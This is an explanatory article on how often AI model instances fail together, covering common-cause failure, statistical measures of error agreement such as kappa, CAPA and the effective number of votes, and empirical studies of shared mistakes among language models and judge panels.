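# Measuring how often AI instances fail together: error correlation and common-cause failure

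## What does it mean for AI instances to fail together?

AI instances fail together when two or more running AI models fail on the same task or within the same period. Reliability engineers study the same problem in equipment, estimating how often it fails and how much protection spares provide. Engineers in the nuclear, chemical and aircraft industries have long known that duplicate pumps, sensors and computers break down together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because they share a design, a supplier or a maintenance crew. Companies now use duplicate AI models too, letting several vote on an answer or having one check another's work. How much this protects them depends on how often the models fail at the same time. Researchers have begun to measure this for language models, mostly in recent preprints, and know much more about frequent errors than about rare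 ones.

### Demands, failures and independence

A language model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that a developer sets by training. An operator can load the same weights onto many machines, and each running copy is an *instance*. Each instance processes its own text, called its context. It also samples each next word at random, using probabilities that the model assigns, so two instances of the same model can answer the same question differently. A group of instances may also run different models.

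A *demand* is one occasion on which a system must produce a correct output, such as a customer's question, an invoice to match or a request to delete a database. What counts as a *failure* is partly a choice. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition covers conduct as well as answers. An agent (a model that can use tools and act) fails if it reaches the right result through an unauthorised action, and succeeds if it hands the case to a human when it lacks support for a conclusion. Judging only the final answers would give a different failure rate from the same logs. The rate also depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the demands that the system meets in use, because a model that rarely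 misreads printed invoices may often misread handwritten ones.

Two failures are *independent* if knowing that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both happening equals the product of their separate probabilities only if they are independent.

A service might send every demand to three instances, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or once in a billion demands. If their failures are fully dependent, so that whenever one instance fails the others do too, all three fail together once in 1,000 demands, and the second and third instances add cost without making the service more reliable. At a million demands a day, the service would average one joint failure about every 2.7 years if failures were independent and a thousand a day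 if they were fully dependent.

Each instance has the same record in both cases, so testing the instances one at a time cannot distinguish the two cases. The three could even fail on different demands every time, and so never all fail at once. Pan and colleagues therefore advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components in a multi-agent system without evidence that the components fail independently.

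Most real systems presumably lie somewhere between full independence and full dependence, and even a little dependence can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose each of three instances fails once in 1,000 demands, and a tenth of those failures come from something that makes all three fail at once. Engineers call this share the beta factor. If the remaining failures are independent, all three instances fail together about once in 10,000 demands. That is a tenth of the failure rate of a single instance, but 100,000 times the rate if all failures were independent. Adding more instances would hardly lower it, because they reduce only the independent part.

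### Three routes to joint failure

Instances can fail together by coincidence. For example, one may have an unlucky sampling draw while another loses its connection on the same demand. The product rule covers only this kind of joint failure.

AI instances can also fail from a shared cause. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026), a work on infrastructure managed by AI agents, describes a hypothetical case in which three monitoring agents that run the same model family all mistake a brief timeout during a network fault for a hardware failure and trigger an unnecessary switch to backup equipment. Reliability engineers call this kind of failure *common-cause failure*. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, a study of software in digital control systems, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) define it as the concurrent failure of two or more components through a shared failure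 cause and a coupling mechanism. In the monitoring example, the timeout is the shared cause, and the common model is a *coupling factor*, a property that components share and through which one cause can affect them all.

A shared cause can make joint failure more likely without making every affected instance fail. Suppose that three instances consult the same document, which is out of date on 1% of demands. On those demands each instance fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, and on all other demands none of them fails. Each instance then fails once in 1,000 demands, but all three fail together once in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the rate expected if their failures were independent overall. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the general case using the covariance of two failures, which measures how far they vary together. This covariance is the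 sum of the average covariance that remains once the state of the shared cause is fixed and the covariance that arises because the cause changes both failure probabilities at once. In the document example the first term is zero, so all of the covariance comes from the second.

The remaining way for instances to fail together is for one instance's failure to cause the next. For example, one agent writes a faulty summary, a second plans from it, and a third carries out the plan. Pan and colleagues describe how the spread of failures depends on how the agents are connected. A chain of agents can lose evidence through repeated summarising, a hub can make its coordinator a single point of failure, and a dense network in which every agent reads every other agent's output can settle on a false consensus.

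Engineers use "common-cause failure" only for failures with a shared cause. These differ from failures that spread in whether correcting one instance would have prevented another's failure. If the first agent had written a correct summary, the second would have planned correctly, so that failure spread. Correcting one of the three monitoring agents would have left the other two just as wrong, because all three failed from a shared cause. Adding more instances protects against coincidental failures. Preventing spread requires checks at the handoffs, or fewer handoffs. A shared cause persists until someone removes it or stops the instances from sharing whatever transmits it.

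The routes are harder to separate in data because each one shows up as two failures on the same demand. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, faced this problem in a preregistered experiment in which one agent hands its work to a second. A failure of the first agent spoils the second agent's input, so spread alone might have explained their joint failures. The researchers therefore also tested arrangements in which the instances received each task separately and never saw one another's output. The failures still coincided far more often than they would if they were independent, which spread cannot explain. The researchers do not claim to know how much of the association in the handoff came from each route.

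Spread and shared cause are even harder to tell apart when one component coordinates the others. If a coordinator sends the same wrong instruction to ten workers, the error has spread from the coordinator, but among the workers it is a shared cause. An analyst therefore has to specify which components the count covers before classifying the failure.

Instances can also fail together because the demand itself is difficult. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, concede that reviewers with no component in common will still miss the same hard inputs. Whether this counts as a common cause is partly a matter of definition, since the instances do share the demand. In practice, an operator can replace a shared tool but usually not a hard question, so some joint failure is likely to remain after every shared component has been removed.

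### What instances can share

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard first step in a common-cause analysis is to list the components that are prone to fail together. In a recent report on its plant risk models, the NRC describes such a group as components that usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI instances, the list of relevant similarities includes more than running the same model.

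| Coupling factor | A fault that could reach every instance | Instances exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A learned misreading of a certain kind of input | All copies of one model version |
| Training data | A false claim that recurs in the training text | Related models, and often models of different developers |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | An ambiguous or mistaken instruction | All instances that run with the same template |
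| Tools | A connector that cuts long records short | Any model that calls the connector |
| Retrieval source | A stale or corrupted document | Any model that reads the document |
| Host | An outage of a region or a login service | Any model that depends on the region or service |
| Updates | A defective release | Everything that takes releases from the same channel |

Several rows apply regardless of which model an instance runs. He and Yu give the case of three different models that all read one corrupted stream of monitoring data, so their three votes rest on the same evidence. He and Yu compare this with three instances of a single model that read separate sources, under a rule that requires two approvals out of three. A wrong majority then takes two separate evidence faults instead of one. Copies of one model can therefore be safer against faults in the evidence. The comparison leaves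 out faults in the model itself, to which all three copies remain exposed.

Whether instances seem independent also depends on how deeply an analyst looks. Two reviewers that use different interfaces seem separate until someone notices that both interfaces query the same database. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for running AI models on scattered machines, likewise notes that replicas hosted in many places can still depend on one identity service, update channel or model registry.

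With evidence and hosting held constant, identical copies with the same prompt and tools have the most in common, followed roughly by different versions or sizes from one developer's model family, and then by models from different developers. Ghanem and Al-Bander turn a similar order into a four-step scale for auditors. An auditor scores 0 if it has the same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and host as the system it audits, and 3 if the two have no learned component in common. On the principle that "unknown is not independent", the auditor cannot score above 1 if a supplier withholds the origin of its model.

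The evidence that instances of one model fail together more than different models do is stronger than the evidence that models from one vendor fail together more than models from different vendors. In the handoff experiment of Bhardwaj and colleagues, two instances of one model both failed on 90.0% of the tasks on which at least one failed (2,177 of 2,418, with a 95% interval of 88.9% to 91.2%). When a different model replaced one of the instances, the association fell in all six comparisons, across three arrangements of agents. Whether the replacement came from the same vendor or another one made no consistent difference. That null result rests on a handful of small models that failed on more than a third of the tasks, so it may not hold for stronger models, but it fits other findings. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites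 earlier work in which models from different providers chose identical wrong answers more often than chance would produce, and concludes that a count of providers may overstate diversity. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) suggests that different model families may share sources of training text, exposure to the same benchmarks and similar habits in following prompts.

### Decisions that depend on the number

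The most direct use of multiple instances is voting. If three independent instances each fail once in 1,000 demands, at least two fail on about three demands in a million, so a majority vote looks about 300 times safer than a single instance. If their failures are fully dependent, the vote is exactly as good as one instance. It also matters whether the wrong answers match. Two instances that give the same wrong answer outvote the correct one, but if their wrong answers differ, there is no majority and the system can call a human.

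Adding voters may not protect against a shared fault. He and Yu consider a rule under which five agents review a change to a computer system and three approvals let it through. If three of the reviewers rely on the same stale data source, that one fault can get a bad change approved. They prove that adding reviewers while the threshold stays at three cannot increase the number of faults needed, because the three exposed reviewers can still approve the change by themselves. To increase that number, the operator has to give some of those three reviewers different evidence or raise the threshold.

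A second decision is whether to let one model check another. This depends on the probability that the checker misses an error *given that the first model has made it*. A checker that does well on ordinary work may do poorly on exactly those errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this concern in software security, where a model tends to miss the same weaknesses when reviewing or testing code as it did when writing it. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that the reviewing agent is very often the same model as the writing agent, with a different prompt.

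Ghanem and Al-Bander model a system and a reviewer that each miss 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, 1% of faults escape both. But if more than 1% of all faults are of a kind that every reviewer with the same components is certain to miss, no number of such reviewers can match one independent reviewer. This result comes from their model, not from measurement, and a perfectly independent reviewer is also an ideal, given what they say about hard inputs. Still, the threshold is low enough that an operator who plans to add a fifth copy of the same reviewer ought to ask whether the money would be better spent on a different kind of check.

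Dependence also determines the worst loss when one model serves many people. The instances then face different demands, and joint failure means many failures within a stated period, such as a day. Suppose a million users each make one request a day, and each request has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. The expected number of failures is 1,000 a day, regardless of how the failures depend on one another. If they are independent, the actual number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, which a company can budget for. If they are fully dependent, no requests fail on 999 days out of 1,000, on average, and all million fail on the remaining day. The average failure rate doesn't show this difference, which would be the main concern for an insurer or a regulator.

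Failures can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite work on decision-makers that use the same model, where people rejected by one tend to be rejected by all. Someone who applies to five such employers therefore has fewer than five independent chances.

Full dependence across a million users is an extreme case, because a flaw in the weights does harm only when a request triggers it, and users ask for different things. A defective update or a mistake in a shared system prompt comes closer to full dependence, since either can reach every conversation on the same day.

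## How is agreement in errors measured?

To measure whether two models fail together, researchers give both the same questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and count how often both get the same question wrong. The many ways to turn that count into a single number can give very different results, ranging from 0.04 to 0.81 for the hypothetical pair of models below.

### One pair of models, nine measures

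Models A and B answer the same 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 40 of the questions, and on 30 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | a = 40 | b = 60 | 100 |
| A right | c = 60 | d = 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | N = 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 10 questions (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). In the table below, s is the number of questions on which both models choose the same wrong option (here, 30).

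| Measure | Formula | Value | Value if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that B is wrong, given that A is wrong | a / (a + b) | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Double-fault rate | a / N | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement | (b + c) / N | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Error Jaccard | a / (a + b + c) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Pearson correlation (ρ) | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa on correctness | (observed − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) | 0.33 | 0 |
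| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | found numerically | 0.61 | 0 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | s / a | 0.75 | 0.33 (wrong options equally likely) |

The conditional probability in the top row is the relevant measure when B checks A's work. B is wrong on 10% of all questions but on 40% of those that A gets wrong. The 40% estimate uses only the 100 questions, out of 1,000, that A gets wrong, so its 95% interval is wide, from 31% to 50%.

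The *double-fault rate* is the share of all questions on which both models fail. It is the most direct estimate of how often a pair of redundant instances would leave an operator without a correct answer. The rate alone doesn't show whether the models' errors are dependent, because two models that each fail independently on 20% of questions would still both fail on 4%.

The documentation of the software library DESlib defines *disagreement* as how often exactly one of two classifiers is correct. The ten questions on which A and B choose different wrong options therefore don't count, so disagreement is 12% although the models' answers differ on 13% of questions. A low value can mean either that two models share their errors or that they make few errors.

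The *error Jaccard*, named after a general measure of overlap between sets, leaves out the 840 questions that both models get right. Of the 160 questions that at least one model fails, both fail 40, so the error Jaccard is 25%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found an error Jaccard of 90.0% for two instances of one model.

The *Pearson correlation* divides the covariance of two error indicators (1 for wrong, 0 for right) by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the joint error rate minus the product of the separate rates, 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Each standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so ρ = 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33. With binary variables, statisticians also call this the phi coefficient. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same relation in reverse, to get the probability that a system and its auditor both miss a fault from their separate miss rates p_A and p_B:

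P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ √[p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)]

If two instances have the same miss rate p, the probability that both miss the same case rises linearly from p² when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) to p when they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

*Cohen's kappa* compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent. A and B are both right or both wrong on 88% of questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is 18 points short of full agreement. A and B exceed that 82% by six points, so their kappa is 6/18, or 0.33. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of image classifiers with people by Geirhos and colleagues, introduced this use of kappa under the name *error consistency*. The name is slightly odd because the measure also counts questions that both get right. *Beyond accuracy*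 defends it by arguing that when both decision-makers are usually right, their few errors provide most of the information about whether they work in the same way.

Kappa and the Pearson correlation are equal here only because A and B have the same error rate. If their error rates differ and their errors are positively correlated, kappa is smaller.

*Yule's Q* rescales the ratio of two odds. When A is wrong, the odds that B is wrong too are 40 to 60. When A is right, they are 60 to 840. The first odds are 9.33 times the second, so Q = (9.33 − 1) / (9.33 + 1) = 0.81.

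The *tetrachoric correlation* assumes that each question has a difficulty score for A and another for B, that both scores follow a normal distribution, and that a model is wrong whenever its score exceeds a threshold. For a 10% error rate, the threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two scores at which both exceed their thresholds on 4% of questions. It has no simple formula, but a numerical search gives 0.61.

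The last measure, *same answer when both are wrong*, is the only one of the nine that takes account of which option a model chose. It is calculated from only 40 questions, so its 95% interval is wide, from 60% to 86%.

### How error rates distort the comparison

Several of these measures change with accuracy even when dependence does not. Two independent models are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 50% if each is right half the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore require a similarity measure to adjust for accuracy, so that good models don't look alike merely because they are good. The error Jaccard has the opposite bias and makes less accurate models look more alike. Between independent models, it is 0.05 if each is wrong on 10% of questions and 0.33 if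 each is wrong on half.

Pearson's correlation and kappa are zero for independent models at any accuracy, which makes them better for comparing pairs, but for dependent models their values still vary with the error rate. Suppose that A and B both improve from a 10% error rate to 1%, while their tetrachoric correlation stays at 0.61. Pearson's correlation falls from 0.33 to 0.19, and the probability that B is wrong when A is wrong falls from 40% to 20%. However, that probability rises from four times B's overall error rate to twenty times, and Yule's Q rises from 0.81 to 0.94. Analysts could therefore use the same data to report that dependence fell or that it rose, so any claim that better models make more or less similar errors has to specify the measure used.

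The tetrachoric correlation stays constant in this example only because the example assumes it does. A two-by-two table can't test the assumption of normal scores, because some correlation fits any table with four filled cells exactly. The tetrachoric correlation is a convenient common scale, but using it to extrapolate to error rates much lower than those in the data is risky.

Unequal error rates cause a separate problem for Pearson's correlation. It can reach 1 only if both models have the same error rate. If A is wrong with probability p and B with a larger probability q, the most the errors can overlap is for B to fail wherever A does, and the correlation is then

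ρ_max = √[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

Suppose A is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions and B on 200, including all of A's 20. B is useless as a checker of A because it fails on every question A gets wrong. Yet Pearson's correlation is 0.29, the highest value possible with these error rates, and kappa is 0.15. Both are lower than in the original example, where B got 60 of A's 100 errors right. The error Jaccard is 0.10.

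Conditional probability is the most reliable measure in this case. B is wrong on 100% of A's errors, but A is wrong on only 10% of B's, so A would make a good checker of B. No symmetric measure can show that difference. Yule's Q is 1 here, as it is whenever all of one model's errors are shared by the other, however many more errors the other makes. Dividing Pearson's correlation by the maximum that the two error rates allow also gives 1, but the result can't be used in formulas that need the ordinary correlation.

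### When both models give the same wrong answer

Eight of the nine measures don't depend on whether A and B chose the same wrong option. This is a serious omission for a vote, because only matching wrong answers can outvote a correct one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Excluding questions that either model answers correctly also keeps high accuracy from inflating the result.

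But some wrong answers match by chance, and this happens more often when a question has fewer options. Kim and colleagues used two leaderboards. On one, every question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. On the other, questions have three to ten options, though most have ten, and the chance level is 0.127. A match rate of 0.40 would be slightly above chance on the first and more than three times chance on the second.

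An analyst can correct for this as in kappa, by subtracting the chance level from the observed rate and dividing by one minus the chance level. With four options, the chance level is about 0.33, so the rate of 0.75 for A and B becomes (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.63.

This correction assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but writers of good multiple-choice questions try to include at least one that is very tempting. Suppose we have ten other wrong answers to a question, of which eight are the same and the other two differ from those eight and from each other. Two wrong answers drawn at random from these ten match with probability (8 × 7) / (10 × 9), or 0.62. If every question were like this, the corrected value for A and B would fall from 0.63 to 0.34. Much of the apparent similarity between these two models would come from wrong options that attract nearly everyone.

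### Two measures that adjust for chance

Goel and colleagues designed *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement*, or CAPA, to deal with accuracy, different mistakes and the models' confidence together. It has the same form as kappa:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is about answers instead of marks. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up these products over all the options, and then averages the sums over all questions. The expected agreement is

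c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option, if they spread their errors evenly.

When only the chosen answers are available, one can compute CAPA by assigning probability 1 to each chosen option. A and B gave the same answer on 870 questions (840 right and 30 wrong), so c_obs = 0.87. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and CAPA is 0.057 / 0.187 = 0.30. This is a little below the error consistency of 0.33 because A and B gave different wrong answers on ten questions. If they had done so on all 40 questions that both got wrong, CAPA would be 0.14, while error consistency would still be 0.33. On questions with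 two options there is only one way to be wrong, so the two measures are identical if only chosen answers are available.

For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues drop the second term of c_exp, because independent models would almost never produce the same wrong string by chance. Without that term, CAPA for A and B is 0.32. With free-text answers, the analyst also has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

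Using probabilities matters most when models are unsure. Goel and colleagues give an example in which one model assigns probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 to two options and another assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Their top choices differ, although the models are almost identical. CAPA's observed agreement on that question is 0.50, which is how often the two would match if each sampled its answer. Even two instances of the same model have an observed agreement of only 0.52 if each assigns 0.6 to one option and 0.4 to the other. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA is always below 1 and approaches 1 only as models become certain. CAPA suits the study of running instances because it measures how often sampled answers match, but a value well below 1 doesn't show that two models have different weights.

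CAPA also counts matching correct answers. That is why A and B would still score 0.14 if none of their wrong answers matched: they are right on the same questions more often than chance would produce. For someone studying redundancy this is a drawback, as Tieman and Markou argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Their own measure, *correlated wrong-answer agreement* (CWA), leaves out the cases in which both models are right:

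CWA = cases with the same wrong answer / cases with at least one wrong answer

For A and B, CWA is 30/160, or 0.19. It equals the error Jaccard times the rate at which they give the same answer when both are wrong (0.25 × 0.75). Tieman and Markou acknowledge that CWA mixes these two quantities, so a moderate value could come from models that often fail together with different answers or from models that seldom fail together but always give the same answer when they do.

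In the experiment, each model answers every question five times, and the researchers compare every run of one model with every run of the other, which gives up to 25 pairings per question. Suppose one model chooses a particular wrong option in three of its five runs, the other chooses the same option in two, and all other runs are right. Six pairings then share a wrong answer. Another six are right on both sides, which leaves 19 with at least one wrong answer, so CWA for that question is 6/19, or 0.32. If the researchers had kept only each model's most frequent answer, they would have recorded the first model as wrong and the second as right, and the data would not have shown that both models tend to choose the same wrong option.

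The chance-adjusted version handles attractive wrong options by looking at other models. For each pair, Tieman and Markou set the two models aside and take the wrong answers of all the rest. They calculate how often two of those wrong answers match on the same question, as in the example with eight answers out of ten, and average this over the questions that both models of the pair got wrong at least once. With h̄ for that average and p_A and p_B for the two error rates, the expected value is

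CWA_exp = p_A p_B / (p_A + p_B − p_A p_B) × h̄

The fraction is the error Jaccard that independent models would have. The adjustment then has the usual form, (CWA − CWA_exp) / (1 − CWA_exp). For A and B, with h̄ = 0.62, the expected value is 0.033 and the adjusted value is 0.16. The adjusted value would be 0.17 if all wrong options were equally tempting. Differences in how tempting the options are hardly matter here because independent models with 10% error rates would seldom both be wrong. They matter much more on very hard tests, where most answers are wrong.

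Whether to subtract the effect of attractive options depends on the purpose. If most models choose the same wrong option because they learned the same false claim from the same training text, the error has a common cause, and a vote among them will fail however many models take part. The adjustment subtracts this shared error as background. A low adjusted value therefore shows that two models are no more alike than models in general, which helps in choosing between pairs, but it does not show that the two are safe to use together. The unadjusted figure is a better guide to that.

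CAPA and CWA rank pairs of models in mostly the same order. On the eight benchmarks with fixed options where Tieman and Markou could calculate both, the rank correlation between the chance-adjusted versions of the two measures ranged from 0.87 to 0.98.

### The effective number of votes

A panel usually has more than two voters, so a measure of its agreement must summarize the whole group. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, collected ten statistics for groups of classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) and observed that diversity had no generally accepted formal definition. Four are averages over pairs of classifiers: Yule's Q, the correlation, the disagreement and the double fault. The other six, including the entropy of the votes and a difficulty index, describe the group as a whole.

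It was not clear which diversity measures would help build a better group of classifiers. *Relationships between combination methods and measures of diversity in combining classifiers* (Shipp and Kuncheva, 2002) compared ten such measures with ten ways of combining classifiers, and its only positive finding concerned the double fault and the difficulty index. The evidence is thin because the study used only two data sets and groups of three classifiers.

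The difficulty index is the variance, across questions, of the share of the group that is right. The share that is wrong has the same variance. For A and B, the share that is wrong is 0 on 840 questions, one half on 120 and 1 on 40, so its variance is 0.060. Two independent models with the same error rates would have a variance of 0.045. The ratio of the two variances is 1.33, which equals 1 + ρ. The same comparison for n voters gives the *effective number of votes*.

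Let each of n voters be wrong with probability p, and let ρ be the average Pearson correlation between the errors of two voters. Each error indicator has variance p(1 − p), and two of them have an average covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of the share of wrong votes adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and divides by n²:

Variance = [p(1 − p) / n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For m independent voters it would be p(1 − p) / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

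n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.33, as for A and B, ten voters have the same variance as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.33) = 2.5 independent voters. Five voters are equivalent to 2.1 independent voters, and a hundred to 2.9. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, which is 3 here, so adding voters with the same average correlation cannot make the panel equivalent to more than three independent voters. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is two.

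The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied it to panels of language models that judge other models' output, and found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli uses Pearson's correlation because the formula's derivation requires it, and warns that kappa is affected by how common errors are as well as by the dependence between judges.

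Kohli also treats the formula as assuming roughly equal correlations between all pairs of judges. As a check, he divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This eigenvalue grows as the judges' errors become more correlated. The method doesn't need equal correlations, and it gave almost the same answer, 2.16 against 2.18. The variance derived above doesn't require equal correlations either, because only their average enters the sum, but it does require equal error rates. If one judge is wrong far more often than the others, its errors account for more of the variance, and the formula is only approximate.

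Correlated errors weaken the evidence from correct votes as much as from wrong ones, because every vote is either right or wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a panel of ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206, which provides only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges, even when its verdict is unanimous. Treating the ten votes as independent would understate the variance of their average by a factor of 2.85 and make the error bars about 40% too short.

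The effective number matches only the variance of the share of wrong votes. It doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, how often every voter is wrong, or whether a panel is worth having. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 judge configurations with an average correlation of 0.36 had an effective number of about 2.6, and the panel did better than any single judge. Kohli's panel has a similar effective number, but its best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better.

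The number also depends on what counts as an error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used questions on which people disagree. Suppose 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third. The usual right-or-wrong marking counts a judge that picks the second label and a judge that picks the third both as wrong, although they depart from human opinion in different directions. Under this marking, the errors of 32 judges were worth about two votes on each of three tasks. When Li and colleagues instead compared the variety of the judges' departures from human opinion with that of randomly drawn human labels, the same panels were worth between 4.2 and 6.5 people. More variety did not guarantee a better panel. Li and colleagues constructed a case in which variety increased while the panel's average moved further from human opinion.

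### Choosing a measure

If a study publishes the four cells of the table and the number of matching wrong answers, readers can choose the measure that suits their decision. From those five counts, they can calculate all nine basic measures, CAPA for chosen answers if the number of options is known, and unadjusted CWA for single runs.

| Question | Measure | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| How often will both models fail on the same demand? | Double-fault rate | 0.04 |
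| If A has failed, how likely is B to fail too? | Conditional probability, in that direction | 0.40 |
| When at least one model fails, how often do both? | Error Jaccard | 0.25 |
| Do errors coincide more than the error rates alone would produce? | Pearson correlation or error consistency | 0.33 |
| Is this pair more dependent than a pair with a different error rate? | Tetrachoric correlation, if normal scores are plausible | 0.61 |
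| Will two wrong votes support the same answer? | Same answer when both are wrong, next to its chance level | 0.75 against 0.33 |
| How alike are the models' answers, allowing for their accuracy? | CAPA | 0.30 |
| Do these two share wrong answers more than models in general do? | Chance-adjusted CWA | 0.16 |
| How much do additional voters steady the vote? | Effective number of votes | 2.5 for ten voters |

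## How often do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models make the same mistakes far more often than independent models would, even when different companies built them. On one large test with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Panels of models from many developers have also done little or no better than their best member. Whether models make more similar mistakes as they improve is harder to establish, because hard questions and faulty answer keys can produce the same pattern.

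### Matching wrong answers on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues analysed answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the other by Stanford's HELM project.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

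Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. An operator who chose them for their different makers would have gained almost nothing, even though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

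Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each property of a pair of models changes the match rate when the other properties stay fixed. On HELM, the predicted rate is 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and sharing a company adds only 0.02. Accuracy matters much more, with a predicted rate of 0.74 if both models are one standard deviation above average and 0.52 if both are one below. On Hugging Face, a shared company adds 0.07 and a shared base architecture adds 0.08. The regression's standard errors are probably too small because it treats each pair as an independent observation, although every Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs.

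Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For the hand-rated part of this set, they took the difference between each model's rating and the human one, and correlated these differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two typical models from different companies. Some of that may come from errors in the human ratings. If a rater was too harsh on one résumé, every model will seem too generous on it, which raises the correlation.

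### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured how this similarity affects a panel of judges. His nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He used 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses is the better explanation, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot answers is better. For all but RewardBench, 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli took their majority label as correct.

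| Test | Average ρ | Effective votes (95% interval) | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 (2.07–2.31) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 (2.21–2.51) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 (2.32–2.69) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 (1.83–2.20) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The intervals cover the choice of items but not the choice of judges, so another panel could fall outside them.

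On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. If an operator had accepted unanimous verdicts without review, about 9% of the accepted verdicts would have been wrong.

Judges from different vendors were not independent. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for the other pairs, but two pairs are too few to say much about families in general. Changing the wording, label order or sampling temperature hardly affected the result, but asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number on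 MNLI to 1.94.

Some of the correlation must come from items that are hard for everyone. Kohli sorted the MNLI items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, and simulated independent judges within each group. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with ten groups. Those figures probably understate the role of difficulty, because an item can be hard for models even when people agree on it.

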